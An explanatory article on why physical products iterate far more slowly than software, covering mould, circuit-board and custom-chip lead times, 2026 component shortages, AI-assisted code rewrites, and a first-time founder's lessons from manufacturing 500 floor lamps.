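# Why manufacturing iterates more slowly than software, and what that means for automating the physical economy with AI

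## What does one round of iteration involve in software and in manufacturing?

Engineers develop manufactured products much as programmers develop software, by iteration. They design something, build it, test it and use what they learn to improve the design. A software team can complete several rounds in a day, while a team making a physical product often waits weeks or months for the result of one round and may get only a few before the product goes on sale. Forecasts of how fast AI and robots could take over physical work depend partly on this difference, since robots and factory machines are themselves manufactured products.

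Slow iteration matters much more for new designs than for old ones. A factory with a proven design can make another hundred thousand units while changing almost nothing. Creating or changing a design takes repeated trial and correction.

An iteration starts at "I need to make a well-defined change" and ends at "I know the result of my attempt to produce that change," according to Samuel Weiss, a former product design engineer at Apple and co-founder of Instrumental, which sells software for tracing faults in electronics production. The time between those two points is the cycle time. By this definition, an iteration isn't finished until someone has tested the new part or run the new code.

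### A change to a program

Suppose a payment page rejects any postcode with a space in it. A programmer edits a few lines on her own computer and runs the program to see whether the fault is gone. She then commits the change, recording it in a shared history from which anyone can retrieve an earlier version. The commit starts automatic tests, often thousands of them, that check whether the edit has broken something elsewhere. A colleague reads the proposed change, known as a pull request, and merges it into the main version of the code. An automated process then copies the new version to the company's servers. Many companies release it to a small share of users first and watch the error rates, then either widen the release or, if something goes wrong, put the old version back.

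Phone apps iterate more slowly because the new version has to reach devices that the company does not control. Spotify has described a weekly release cycle for its app. It splits off a release version and from then on accepts only critical fixes to it, leaving less urgent changes for a later version. It then offers the release version as a public beta and has its teams test their own features by hand.

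### A change to a physical part

Now suppose a plastic clip inside a handheld barcode scanner snaps when someone drops the scanner. An engineer thickens the clip in a computer model and updates the drawing, which gives each dimension and its tolerance, meaning how much the dimension can vary without the part failing. She checks that the thicker clip still clears the circuit board beside it, and that molten plastic will fill the new shape and cool without warping. The second check is an example of design for manufacturing, which means changing a design so that the chosen production process can make it reliably and cheaply. Weiss estimates that the design phase, including formal reviews, takes a couple of weeks.

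The engineer then sends the drawing out to be made. Many companies that sell hardware own no factory and hire a contract manufacturer, which makes products to other companies' designs and buys many of the parts from its own suppliers. A supplier quotes a price and a date for the new clip. A 3D printer can make five clips overnight, but to make fifty thousand the supplier has to recut the steel mould or make another. A new mould takes eight to sixteen weeks, according to *The function call returns before the world has changed*, an essay on the systems-engineering site SE-Trends. Moulds are part of a product's tooling, which also includes the dies, fixtures and test equipment made specially for its design.

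Testing the clip alone shows little, so the factory has to assemble whole scanners around it. Weiss says even a small change to one component can require tens or hundreds of different parts to arrive at the same time. He says simpler parts take weeks to make, complex ones take months, and final assembly then takes two weeks or more. Technicians then test the scanners under mechanical and environmental stress. Most results take a few days to two weeks, but long-term life tests can run for months. The scanners then ship to customers, but those sold before the change still have the weak clip.

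With three weeks for the part and one for testing, the round takes about eight weeks. Weiss estimates that a hardware iteration lasts about a hundred times as long as a software one, which fits, since eight weeks is 320 working hours and a hundredth of that is a little over three hours. The blogger cushychicken, in *Software = Agile! Hardware = Waterfall!*, gives a much smaller ratio, with two weeks for software and two months for electronics. Both figures are practitioners' rough estimates, and they measure different things. The blogger counts the time until the product ships, including code review and quality testing, whereas Weiss counts only the time until the engineer knows whether the change worked. Software's advantage is greater in finding out whether a change works than in shipping the product.

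Long rounds also change how people work. A programmer tries plan A and turns to plan B if it fails. Weiss argues that a hardware team with its next build booked months ahead has to start plans B, C and D alongside plan A, because waiting for A to fail would delay the team by a whole round. The extra plans take design effort, parts and test time, and the team will throw most of that work away.

### What makes software cycles cheap

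SE-Trends attributes the speed of software to the economics of change: copying costs almost nothing, a change can be undone, and feedback arrives within seconds to hours. It treats agile working methods (short planning periods, small releases) as a consequence of these economics. It says hardware has none of the three properties, which is broadly right, though each needs some qualification.

The first difference between software and manufacturing is in copying. In an earlier version of his article *Hardware engineers get more dates*, Weiss observes that software, once built, is "built forever", while a new hardware design needs entirely new parts. Each scanner uses up plastic, machine time and labour. Mass production lowers the cost of copying, since a mould that cost tens of thousands of dollars can stamp out clips for pennies apiece, but only as long as the shape stays the same. Manufacturers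 therefore have to commit to a design to get cheap copies, which programmers never have to do.

Software teams routinely undo changes and rely heavily on being able to. The best figures come from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by a research group at Google. About 38 percent of respondents said that more than 16 percent of their changes degraded the service and needed a fix, and over half said they usually recovered within a day. Some software mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting customer data, but they are exceptions. A scanner maker that shipped one bad change in six would soon be recalling products, because the metal would already be cut and the units would already be in people's homes.

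Feedback from a physical test requires a rig, which somebody also has to build. SE-Trends notes that companies that adopt two-week planning periods while waiting sixteen weeks for a tool learn no faster. It advises moving decisions into models, simulations and prototypes, where a change still costs little. A simulation has all three of software's properties, so long as it matches the world. The essay gives an example in which it does not. A car has a hydraulic service brake and a mechanical parking brake, and its control software has three states: both released, service brake on, and parking brake on. To switch from the parking brake to the service brake, the software releases the first and applies the second. Real brakes take several hundred milliseconds to respond, so on a slope the car starts to roll before the service brake takes hold. This design would pass a simulation in which the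 brakes act instantly, and the fault would appear only in a real car.

### The builds before mass production

Because each round is so expensive, hardware companies group many changes into a few large scheduled builds. They start with prototypes, which they make to learn from, usually by a different process from the one the factory will use. A printed or hand-machined scanner can show whether the parts fit and the device is comfortable to hold, but testing a printed clip reveals little about the strength of a moulded one. Weiss says that cheap prototyping tools have made this early stage quite like software, but that the benefit does not last into the later builds.

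In consumer electronics, three validation builds usually follow. Engineers use the engineering validation test (EVT) to find out whether the design works. They assemble a small batch from parts as close to the final ones as they can get, then check that every function works, the electronics stay cool enough and everything fits.

The design validation test (DVT) checks whether the product meets its full specification when its parts come from production tooling. The company drops units, exposes them to heat and humidity, and presses their buttons thousands of times. At this stage, it also normally seeks the safety and radio approvals required for sale. A design that passed EVT can fail DVT because a moulded housing flexes in a way that a machined one did not.

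The design should be settled by the production validation test (PVT), which tests the factory. Workers build the product on the real line, with the real fixtures and test stations, at or near the planned speed. The company measures how many units the line produces per hour and what fraction of them are good. If the results are good enough, it often sells these units. A weak clip becomes more expensive to fix at each stage. Fixing it requires a new prototype part at EVT and a recut mould at DVT. At PVT, it can also mean leaving the line idle and taking apart a stock of finished scanners. Other industries use different names and more stages, but they also check the design first and then the production process.

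### How quickly software ships, and what AI has changed

In his foreword to the DORA report, Gene Kim recalls that just over a decade ago software releases involved hundreds of risky manual steps, and companies dared to make them only once a year. Automated testing and deployment made more frequent releases possible, and by 2015 Amazon was making 136,000 deployments a day.

Most teams are much slower than that. In DORA's survey, which ran in June and July 2025, 9 percent of respondents said that a committed change reached users in under an hour. A total of 24 percent said it did so within a day, and a total of 56 percent within a week. For 15 percent it took more than a month. DORA measures from when the programmer commits the code, so these figures leave out the time spent writing it. In the same survey, 16 percent released on demand, several times a day, while 24 percent released less than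 once a month.

AI has shortened the writing of code more than any other step. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the clearest case so far. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the crashes that resulted. Rust, another language, rejects many memory errors before a program can run. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, which took 11 days.

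He began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to map one language onto the other, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. At its peak the system produced 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Claude ran the tests, fixed what failed and ran them again. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Over about a week the project went through 135 rounds of building and testing, some of them partial. At eight weeks a round, 135 rounds on a physical product would take more than twenty years.

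Sumner puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but the code and its history are open to inspection. The task also suited the method unusually well, because there was a complete working original to copy and tests to show when the copy was right. Checking continued after the code was written. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but did not yet trust it enough for a numbered release. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and 11 rounds of security review followed. On 19 July the programmer Willison (2026) found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding tool on his own machine, while Bun's latest ordinary release still dated from before the merge. Even so, AI had made a costly commitment reversible. Sumner writes that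 the choice of language for a project like his had until very recently been "a one-way decision", as a manufacturer's choice of tooling more or less still is.

Across ordinary companies the effect is smaller and uneven. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports 76 percent more pull requests, prototypes in minutes instead of days or weeks, and an update of the Java code behind its services in three days. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, and was reworking its testing and its ability to roll changes back. In DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, which covers more than 500 organisations, median weekly pull requests per engineer rose by 37 percent over four quarters, to 1.94. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery*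 (2026) shows that daily automated build-and-test runs hosted by the company rose by 97 percent in a year for the top 5 percent of teams, but by only 4 percent for the median team. Bowley's *More code, less delivery* cautions that such runs are not releases. All these figures also count changes, and a team can make twice as many changes without finishing any one of them sooner.

How much a team gains from AI seems to depend on how fast the rest of its cycle is. Kim cites a trial at Adidas in which teams with fast feedback gained 20 to 30 percent in productivity from AI, while teams tied to a slow central business system gained little or nothing. Most hardware teams are like the second group. AI can help them draw the clip, but making the mould takes as long as before.

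Some software teams are in that position too. Aviation authorities expect the makers of flight software to trace every requirement through to code and tests, and they expect more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device's software can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration before the maker may sell the changed device. This kind of code also controls a physical machine, so some of the testing has to happen on that machine, at its speed. A programmer may finish an edit in an afternoon and wait months to see it in use.

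## Where do the weeks and the money go when a physical part has to change?

Manufacturers spend most of the weeks waiting for suppliers and most of the money on tooling and other things that fit only one design. Both amounts vary enormously by part. If the barcode scanner needs a thicker clip, a toolmaker may be able to alter the existing mould in a week or two. A new circuit board can take from a few days to several months. A new version of a custom chip often takes half a year, and its tooling alone can cost more than ten million dollars.

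### A moulded or die-cast part

An injection mould consists of two blocks of steel or aluminium with a hollow between them in the shape of the part. A machine forces molten plastic into the hollow, and cooling channels in the metal draw off the heat. Once the plastic is solid, the blocks separate and pins push the part out. If a hook or side hole would trap the part, the toolmaker adds metal pieces that slide out of the way before the pins move.

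A toolmaker first designs a new mould, deciding where its two halves meet, where the plastic enters and where pins push the finished part out. These choices are hard to reverse once the metal is cut, so the part's designer often approves them first, according to Mack's *Tooling*, a moulding company's guide. Buyers tend to forget this review when they plan, but a toolmaker's quoted lead time usually starts only when both sides have agreed on the mould's design, which can be weeks after the order.

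Mack estimates that the first samples take 2 to 16 weeks, depending on the mould's size and complexity, while SE-Trends gives 8 to 16 weeks. The moulder makes these samples, known as T1, in the production plastic. Engineers measure and test them, the toolmaker corrects the mould, and the moulder runs it again. WunderMold, another moulding company, allows two to four weeks for these trials. Polishing or texturing the surfaces then takes a week or two more and ends with another set of samples. Together, Mack's and WunderMold's figures give roughly 5 to 22 weeks between approving the mould design and approving the parts. The moulder still has to find the temperatures, pressures and times at which the production machine reliably makes good parts.

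A phone stand made through Fictiv, a company that arranges manufacturing for its customers, shows what the corrections involve. The first samples had five faults:

- Faint lines showed where the molten plastic had split around an obstacle and met again on the far side.
- The pins had left deep marks.
- A thin film of soft plastic had leaked out along a joint in the mould.
- A thick section had shrunk as it cooled.
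- The hinge was so loose that the stand came apart too easily.

The factory dealt with the first four problems by running the mould hotter, resetting the pins, tightening the joint and adding a cooling channel. Only the hinge needed a new design. The designer thickened the hinge pin and stiffened the snap that held it in place, and the second set of samples fitted securely.

He could make that change quickly because he had deliberately started with a loose hinge. A mould is the reverse of the part, with steel wherever the part has empty space. The toolmaker can add plastic to the part by cutting away a little more steel, but removing plastic means putting steel back, either by welding metal on and machining it to shape or by fitting a new insert. The heat of welding can distort or crack hardened steel, and the repair may leave a visible mark on every part made afterwards. Engineers therefore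 make uncertain features slightly too small at first, an approach they call "steel-safe" design. The scanner's clip needs the easier change, since thickening it means removing steel. If the clip had been too stiff to snap into place, thinning it would have cost more and taken longer.

Manufacturers make many metal parts in a similar way, by forcing molten aluminium or zinc into a steel die. The Star's *Gigacasting 2.0* (2023), on Tesla's plan to cast the underbody of a car in one piece, reports one specialist's estimate that each machining tweak to a large test mould costs $100,000 and remaking the mould costs $1.5 million. Another specialist put the whole design process at about $4 million. A design might need half a dozen tweaks or more before the casting fits well, survives a crash and does not rattle. Six tweaks would cost $600,000, less than half the cost of remaking the mould. These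 prices apply to castings the size of a car floor, and Tesla turned to test moulds of printed sand to avoid them.

### Why a prototype proves little about the moulded part

Cheap printed or machined prototypes are a poor guide to a moulded part's strength and exact dimensions, because their material never flowed through a mould. If they were a better guide, an engineer could settle the design on them and would need only one mould.

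A 3D printer builds a part in layers, and the part breaks more easily between layers than across them. A milling machine cuts a part from a solid block, which has about the same strength throughout. Moulded plastic is weaker along the lines where two streams of molten plastic met in the mould. It also shrinks as it cools, and thick sections shrink more than thin ones, so surfaces sink and flat parts bend. A machined clip can therefore survive a drop test that the moulded clip fails, while a printed clip can snap in a test that the moulded clip would pass.

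Computer analysis helps with some of this. Before anyone cut the mould for the phone stand, Fictiv's design review predicted the lines in the plastic and the marks from the pins. But only real samples showed that the marks were too deep and the hinge too loose.

Another way round the problem is to make a cheap mould quickly. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Cost-Benefit Assessment of Additive Manufacturing for Injection Molds* (2026) compares moulds printed in a special resin with machined aluminium ones and finds that printing cuts the wait from weeks or months to between two and five days. Parts from a printed mould have at least been through the moulding process. But resin carries heat away much more slowly than metal, so a part may shrink differently than it would in a metal mould, and resin moulds wear out sooner. The laboratory expects printed moulds to complement conventional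 tooling.

The savings can be larger when the mould is under less stress. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *3D printed tooling holds promise for appliance manufacturing* reports that researchers working with Whirlpool printed and machined a mould for refrigerator doors in one day, whereas casting one can take 14 weeks. That mould only has to support a plastic liner while insulating foam expands behind it, while an injection mould has to withstand far higher pressure thousands of times a day.

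### A circuit board

To change a circuit board, an engineer edits the circuit diagram and then the layout, which sets the position of each component and the route of every copper track. A small correction takes hours or days. The board factory etches the tracks into sheets of laminate, a glass fabric stiffened with resin and covered with copper. It presses several sheets together, drills holes through the stack and plates the holes with copper to connect the layers. An assembly line then prints solder paste onto the board through a stencil, places the components by machine and melts the solder in an oven.

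Electronics engineers can test some electrical fixes much faster than they can get a new board, a shortcut that toolmakers lack. A technician cuts a track on the existing board with a knife and solders a thin wire across to another point. If the fault disappears, the engineer knows the same afternoon that the change works and can put it into the next layout. This doesn't work for tracks buried inside the board or for very fast signals, which a loose wire would distort.

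That lead time used to be short too, because specialised factories could make simple printed circuit boards (PCBs) in a few days. In 2026 the construction of AI data centres has made boards scarce. The Global Electronics Association, the trade body for electronics manufacturers, warned of the shortage in November in *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). According to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026), orders rose by 56.1 percent in the year to September, while shipments rose by only 13.3 percent. Boards with many layers now take 16 to 20 weeks or more, and the association expects no real relief before the middle of 2028.

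A typical circuit board has about 12 layers, while boards for AI servers are moving to between 40 and 60, and each added layer uses more glass fabric, resin and copper. Makers of ordinary boards compete for the same materials. The German board maker ILFA reported in March that standard laminate was taking about four weeks to arrive, up from a few days. Many factories had three to four months of orders waiting and considered rush jobs case by case, according to Evertiq's *PCB lead times extend as material shortages and AI demand strain supply* (2026).

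The shortage had worsened by autumn. NCAB Group, a board supplier, says in *Keeping your supply chain moving* (2026) that factories were getting about 70 percent of their usual supply of one common thickness of laminate and bidding on the open market for the rest. Two large Chinese producers had stopped making thicker grades. In Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026), two more board companies forecast that glass fabric will not become much easier to get before 2028. All these companies gain when customers order early, so they have a reason to sound alarmed, but their accounts agree closely.

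Components can take longer to arrive than the board. The scanner needs a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. In July a distributor was quoting 52 weeks for microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics, and Analog Devices had told customers to expect six months for some of its chips (Jay Liu, 2026, *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity*). By September the wait for the microcontrollers had reportedly passed a year (Angel Liu, 2026, *STMicro lead times top 1 year, boosting Taiwan chip makers*). Among capacitors, only some high-specification ones have such long waits, and supplies of mainstream ones remain fairly stable (Wang, 2026, *AI server demand pushes high-end MLCC lead times toward 40 weeks*).

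A new layout that uses parts already on hand may be ready to test within weeks, while one that needs a new microcontroller can take a year. To get round a shortage, the team can choose a different microcontroller that is in stock, but it will probably have its pins in other places and need different code, so the team will have to redo the layout and part of the software.

### A custom chip

Most companies that make products like the scanner buy standard chips. Those that design their own face the slowest and most expensive iterations of all. A chip factory, or fab, builds up a chip in dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon. It prints each pattern by shining light through a stencil-like plate called a photomask. Each layer needs its own mask, and a new design needs a new set.

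SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, written as the industry was moving to the 3-nanometre generation, gives typical prices for a set of masks. Generation names once described the size of a chip's smallest features, and lower numbers are newer. A set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90- to 45-nanometre generations, more than $1 million at 28 nanometres, more than $10 million at 7, and nearly $40 million at 3. The company pays this before it has any chips to test.

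Making the chips then takes two to four months for a design with 60 to 80 patterned layers, because fabs generally need a day or more per layer. Cutting up the silicon, packaging the chips and testing them add several weeks. If engineers find a fault they cannot work around in software, they have to do what the industry calls a respin, which means correcting the design, ordering new masks and waiting again.

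Chip designers prepare for respins, much as mould designers prepare for changes to a mould. They scatter unused logic gates across the chip so that a later fix may need only new wiring between existing gates. Because the wiring is in the upper layers, the company can then replace only the masks for those layers. If it has held back some half-finished wafers, it also avoids waiting for the lower layers to be made again.

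Respins have become almost universal among the custom-chip projects in the industry's main survey, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on custom chips and the rest on chips that users can reconfigure after purchase. Only 5 percent of the custom-chip respondents said their first version was good enough to produce (first-silicon success), down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens EDA says the overwhelming majority went through several versions before production.

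In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster of Siemens EDA says the first-time success rate was historically about 30 percent and had fallen to 24 percent before the drop to 14. But the survey began recruiting people differently in 2024, so results from before and after that year are hard to compare. The fall from 14.4 to 5 percent isn't affected by that change, but it is based on few projects, since 5 percent of 320 people is 16. Many respondents also worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design, so a company making a simple sensor chip on an old process probably does better than 5 percent.

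The failures happen even though checking takes up about half of project time. Engineers simulate each block of a chip and often run the product's software on an emulator before they order masks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the hardest faults now appear between blocks that were each correct on their own. Power-saving circuits, software and security features may all pass their separate tests and then interfere with each other under a real workload. The survey cannot establish that this explains the decline, because many things about chips changed at once. If this is the cause, even very thorough tests of each block will miss such faults.

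Two respins at the 7-nanometre generation, each with a full set of masks, would bring the total cost of masks to more than $30 million. Each respin would also take five months, delaying the product by ten months in total.

### How the delays combine

The team cannot assemble the scanner until all its parts have arrived. Suppose a new clip takes three weeks, a new board six and a new microcontroller twenty. The build starts after twenty weeks, even if a supplier delivers the clip in two days. Engineers use the term critical path for the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, and the build can start sooner only if that path gets shorter.

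Having many parts makes delays more likely, even when each supplier is reliable. If a build needs 100 parts, and each has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time regardless of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Weiss points out in Instrumental's *Build Better Handbook* that one late part holds up the testing and redesign of every other component. Teams often try to catch up by cutting short the design and test phases, which puts the next build at risk. Some slip into what he calls "continuous build mode", assembling units from whichever versions of the parts have arrived and using up time and material without stopping to learn from the results.

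Much of the wait for each part is time in a queue. SE-Trends argues that waits for approvals, test slots and suppliers' answers together take many times as long as the work itself, and that no schedule shows them because no single department causes them. It gives no measurements, but queueing theory makes the claim plausible. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random and vary in length, and the average wait is the average job time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of the time that the machine is busy. If jobs take three days on average, the average wait is 12 days when the machine is busy 80 percent of the time and 57 days when it is busy 95 percent of the time. Suppliers make the most money when their machines are nearly always busy, so a customer with a small urgent order usually joins a long queue.

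Suppliers also prefer large batches, because setting up a machine costs the same for 50 parts as for 5,000, so they set minimum orders. If a custom spring costs 40 cents but the supplier won't sell fewer than 5,000, a team that needs only 50 for its test scanners pays $2,000, or $40 for each spring it uses.

Finally, a change can make existing stock worthless. Scrapping 20,000 old clips at five cents each costs $1,000, while scrapping 20,000 assembled circuit boards at $30 each costs $600,000. Long lead times make this worse because companies have to order far ahead. A company that sells 5,000 scanners a month and waits a year for its microcontrollers has about 60,000 of them on order, often on terms that rule out cancelling. A redesign around a better chip would leave it with a year's supply of the old one. The shortages of 2026 therefore make changes more expensive as well as slower.

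### How many rounds fit into a year?

If a product's redesign takes four weeks, its new mould ten and its tests two, one round lasts 16 weeks. A team that waits for each result before starting the next round completes three rounds in a year, while a software team that releases every working day completes about 250.

| Kind of change | Weeks per round | Complete rounds in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Daily software release | one working day | about 250 |
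| Existing mould recut in two weeks | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 6 |
| New mould | 4 + 10 + 2 = 16 | 3 |
| New mould and three weeks of corrections | 4 + 10 + 3 + 2 = 19 | 2 |
| New board with a 52-week microcontroller | 4 + 52 + 2 = 58 | 0 |

The team could start a redesign every four weeks without waiting for the previous mould. It would then begin 13 rounds a year, but it would send each design to the toolmaker before it had results from the previous three. The team would pay for many more moulds and repeat mistakes it had not yet discovered.

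Most teams put many changes into each round rather than testing them one at a time. Suppose each mould costs $40,000 and the engineers want to try 30 improvements. Making a new mould for each improvement would cost $1.2 million and take more than nine years. Putting ten into each of three moulds would cost $120,000 and take less than one year. That is usually the sensible choice for a physical product, although a software team would consider it reckless to release so many untested changes at once.

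Bundling changes makes failures harder to explain. If each change has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a fault, a round of ten changes has a 65 percent chance of introducing at least one. When the new scanner fails its drop test, any of the ten changes could be the cause. So could any of the 45 pairs, since two changes can be harmless separately but cause a fault together.

A programmer with the same problem can undo half of the changes, rerun the tests and keep halving the list, which finds one bad change among ten in at most four tries. Automated tools do this in minutes. If every try needed a new mould and another 16-week round, four tries would take more than a year. Engineers can often find the fault faster by measuring the broken parts, or by fitting old parts into a new scanner one at a time until it stops failing. But the old parts may not fit if the team has changed both sides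 of a joint in the same round.

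## What do software engineers find when they move into hardware production?

Software engineers who start making physical products mostly make mistakes they would recognise from software, such as leaving out a value, swapping two names or testing under the wrong conditions. But they find these mistakes weeks or months later than they are used to, and correcting them can mean cutting new steel or repairing products one at a time.

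Simon Berens left a software job in January 2025, sold about $400,000 worth of a very bright floor lamp through crowdfunding, and then had to make 500 of them. *Lessons learned shipping 500 units of my first hardware product* (Berens, 2026) describes what went wrong.

### From the campaign to the customers

The lamp, called Brighter, is 6 feet 3 inches tall, weighs about 50 pounds and contains hundreds of LEDs. Its campaign page, Indiegogo's *Brighter*, advertised 50,000 lumens, about fifty times the light of an ordinary bulb. By 14 March 2025, 350 backers had pledged $355,705. The page listed an estimated shipping date of May, although the product was still classed as a prototype. BackerClub's *Brighter* gives the final total as $418,154, against a goal of $15,000. One reviewer there liked the lamp but warned that the schedule was a risk because this was its creator's first project. Berens,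 the creator, had never made hardware and was counting on learning fast with help from a few engineers.

Berens's prototype lamp produced 39,000 lumens, 22 percent less than the campaign had promised. He had advertised a figure the lamp hadn't reached, and he discovered the shortfall after customers had started paying. According to Hackaday's *Lessons Learned After A Head-First Dive Into Hardware Manufacturing*, he raised the output to about 60,000 lumens before handing the design to a Chinese factory. Unless the new LEDs were more efficient, 54 percent more light also meant about 54 percent more heat to remove. The redesign used up part of an already short schedule, but at least the factory had not yet made the heatsink mould. A web company that promises pages in under a second can time them the same afternoon and keep making them faster after launch.

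In April the United States raised its new tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, then cut them to 30 percent in May. Berens had sold the lamps for an average of about $800. If a lamp cost $400 to make, the duty at the peak would have been $580, and he would have lost money on every one he imported. He doubts that anyone could have foreseen such steep increases. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, one reader replied that Donald Trump had proposed tariffs of 60 percent or more on Chinese goods during his campaign. Another noted that odds on a betting market had often implied less than a 5 percent chance of a tariff above 40 percent in Trump's first hundred days. An importer could reasonably have expected a tariff, but not one this large. Software companies face no close equivalent, since downloads carry no import duty.

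The heatsink, a finned block of metal that draws heat away from the LEDs, needed a two-ton casting mould. Through a misunderstanding, the factory moved the mould's pins in among the fins, and the castings came out with metal cylinders in them. Fixing this while the mould was still a drawing would have cost almost nothing, but Berens noticed it on a visit to the factory, after the toolmaker had cut the steel. The factory had to remake half of the mould, and it and Berens split the cost equally. Hackaday reports that months of messages and repeated trips followed before the first lamps shipped, though the heatsink was not the only reason. A software contractor who misread a specification this badly would probably deliver code that failed its first test, and undoing the change would take minutes.

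Another fault was in the design of the circuit board, which had swapped labels. It showed up when the team connected the controls as the labels indicated. The controls did not work, and the team's measurements made no sense. Moving a wire takes a minute, but finding a fault like this takes longer, because an engineer will usually suspect the part, the solder and the meter before the printed label. A programmer who swaps two values of different types often gets an error message before the program runs. If the types match, the swap can go unnoticed for longer, but she can print both values to see what they are.

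Customers found the next two problems. The knobs on the first lamps scraped when turned because a drawing had left out one spacing. A reader of the post suggested that the powder coating, a baked-on layer of paint, had filled the gap the knobs needed. The factory reworked the lamps within a few days, but some were already in people's homes. A similar mistake in software, such as two overlapping buttons on a web page, would be obvious the first time anyone opened the page, and one correction would reach every user.

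Then buyers reported that a cable inside the lamp was too short to connect. Berens hadn't specified its length, and workers had left too little of it sticking out of the post. As one reader observed, an assembler could have prevented this only by noticing the problem, working out what it meant and persuading a supervisor to ask for a new specification. A program with a missing setting usually stops with an error or falls back on a documented default, but the factory chose a length itself and kept building. *Beyond the Prototype* (Khurana and Hodges, 2020), a study of small hardware producers, points out that correcting a product after sale means handling every affected unit. With a 50-pound lamp, that takes much more work than publishing a software update.

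The first batch had other faults too. Many of the screwdrivers packed with the lamps were bad. One buyer, who liked his lamp very much, found blotches of paint between the circuit board and the heatsink. The paint impeded the flow of heat, so he removed it with a rotary tool. He also criticised the path of the cooling air. Berens thanked him and said he was already working on the airflow. That change will come in a later batch.

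### What changed in his work

Berens concluded that "anything not precisely specified and tested would without fail go wrong". He now puts far more weight on complete specifications, which have to include things a programmer would never think of as decisions, such as the length of a cable's free end or the thickness of the paint. If the specification omits one of these, the factory has to choose for itself, and because it has a fixed price to meet, it will often choose the cheapest option.

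He also began planning further ahead, because he had to settle the shape of a heatsink before he could hold a real one. But planning ahead does not require designing everything at once. One of the people Khurana and Hodges interviewed regretted putting every feature into a complicated ten-layer circuit board and aiming straight for 5,000 or 10,000 units. He thought he would have learned more, and faster, by testing the parts of the system separately in batches of 50 or 100, which is close to how a programmer would normally work.

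Budgeting also mattered more. A small software company spends most of its money on salaries, and it can slow down when money is short. A hardware company pays for moulds and parts before it has anything to deliver, and a mistake at that point can put it in debt. Crowdfunding gave Berens cash early but also fixed his prices before he knew his costs. Both founders and their advisers told Khurana and Hodges that people consistently underestimate the cost of bringing hardware to market. About half of the founders had made no profit, some after many years.

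Programmers can download most of the components they need in seconds, but in hardware, chasing suppliers became part of the job. One founder in the same study didn't check the supply of a microcontroller until late, ordered it in January and waited about three months. Suppliers may not tell customers when they are running late, so a customer who asks every few days learns of a delay sooner and has more time to find another source.

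Berens also learned to test many units, because manufactured copies differ slightly, unlike copies of a program. If 5 percent of lamps have a fault, testing one lamp will miss it 95 percent of the time. Testing 20 gives a 64 percent chance of including at least one bad lamp, and it takes 59 to raise that chance to 95 percent. But if all the cables were too short, testing a single lamp would have revealed it, provided the tester assembled it exactly as a customer would.

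Measurements vary too. Berens complained that a dimension seemed to change every time he blinked. A mechanical engineer who had become a programmer recommended a gauge study, in which several people measure the same parts several times. If one person's readings of one part differ by as much as the parts differ from each other, the measuring method is too inconsistent to sort good parts from bad. Some software tests also pass and fail at random, but most give the same result every time.

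His last lesson was to visit factories early. All but one of the other founders whom Khurana and Hodges interviewed had visited their manufacturers, and most who used distant factories decided that time on the factory floor was essential. One said that doing everything remotely had taken much longer. A closer relationship with a manufacturer can also lead to advice that a customer would not know to ask for. One board manufacturer suggested moving part of a layout by half an inch, and the price of each board fell from $89 to $12.

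### Other people who crossed over

Samuel Weiss moved in the opposite direction, from designing hardware at Apple to leading a software team at Instrumental. He writes in an Instrumental article that a software team can use its past productivity to predict when it will finish, while a hardware team must meet build dates set months ahead. Weiss thinks better tools could make the two kinds of work more alike, since most hardware engineers have had nothing like a programmer's debugger. His company sells such a tool, so he has an interest in the argument, but Berens's trouble with the swapped labels is a good example of the problem.

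A product manager at Square, which makes card readers for small shops, moved to its hardware after working on software there and, for six years before that, at Facebook. A software product manager at Square might deal with two or three engineering teams. The manager counted nine for the card reader, excluding the manufacturer and the certification bodies. Adding blue lights to the reader's red and green ones halfway through development would mean redesigning the board, finding new components, confirming that the factory could build it, testing again and updating the reader's code, which could take weeks in all. Changing a colour on a screen usually takes minutes, not counting testing and release. The manager also described "points of no return" in hardware, like the one Berens reached when the factory cut his mould.

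The manager also had to think about packaging, deliveries, returns and repairs. The creator of Espruino, a small programmable circuit board, described a similar surprise in Make: magazine. As a programmer, he didn't think 500 downloads was many, but 500 kits seemed like a lot once he had to pack and label them and make sure they arrived.

Stephen Hawes, by contrast, was a hardware developer who borrowed methods from software. He had built a prosthetic hand at college and worked at Formlabs, a maker of 3D printers. In 2019 he sold a light-up bow tie and soldered thousands of components by hand, which led him to design a machine that places components on circuit boards. He describes the company he founded to sell the machine in *Opulo*.

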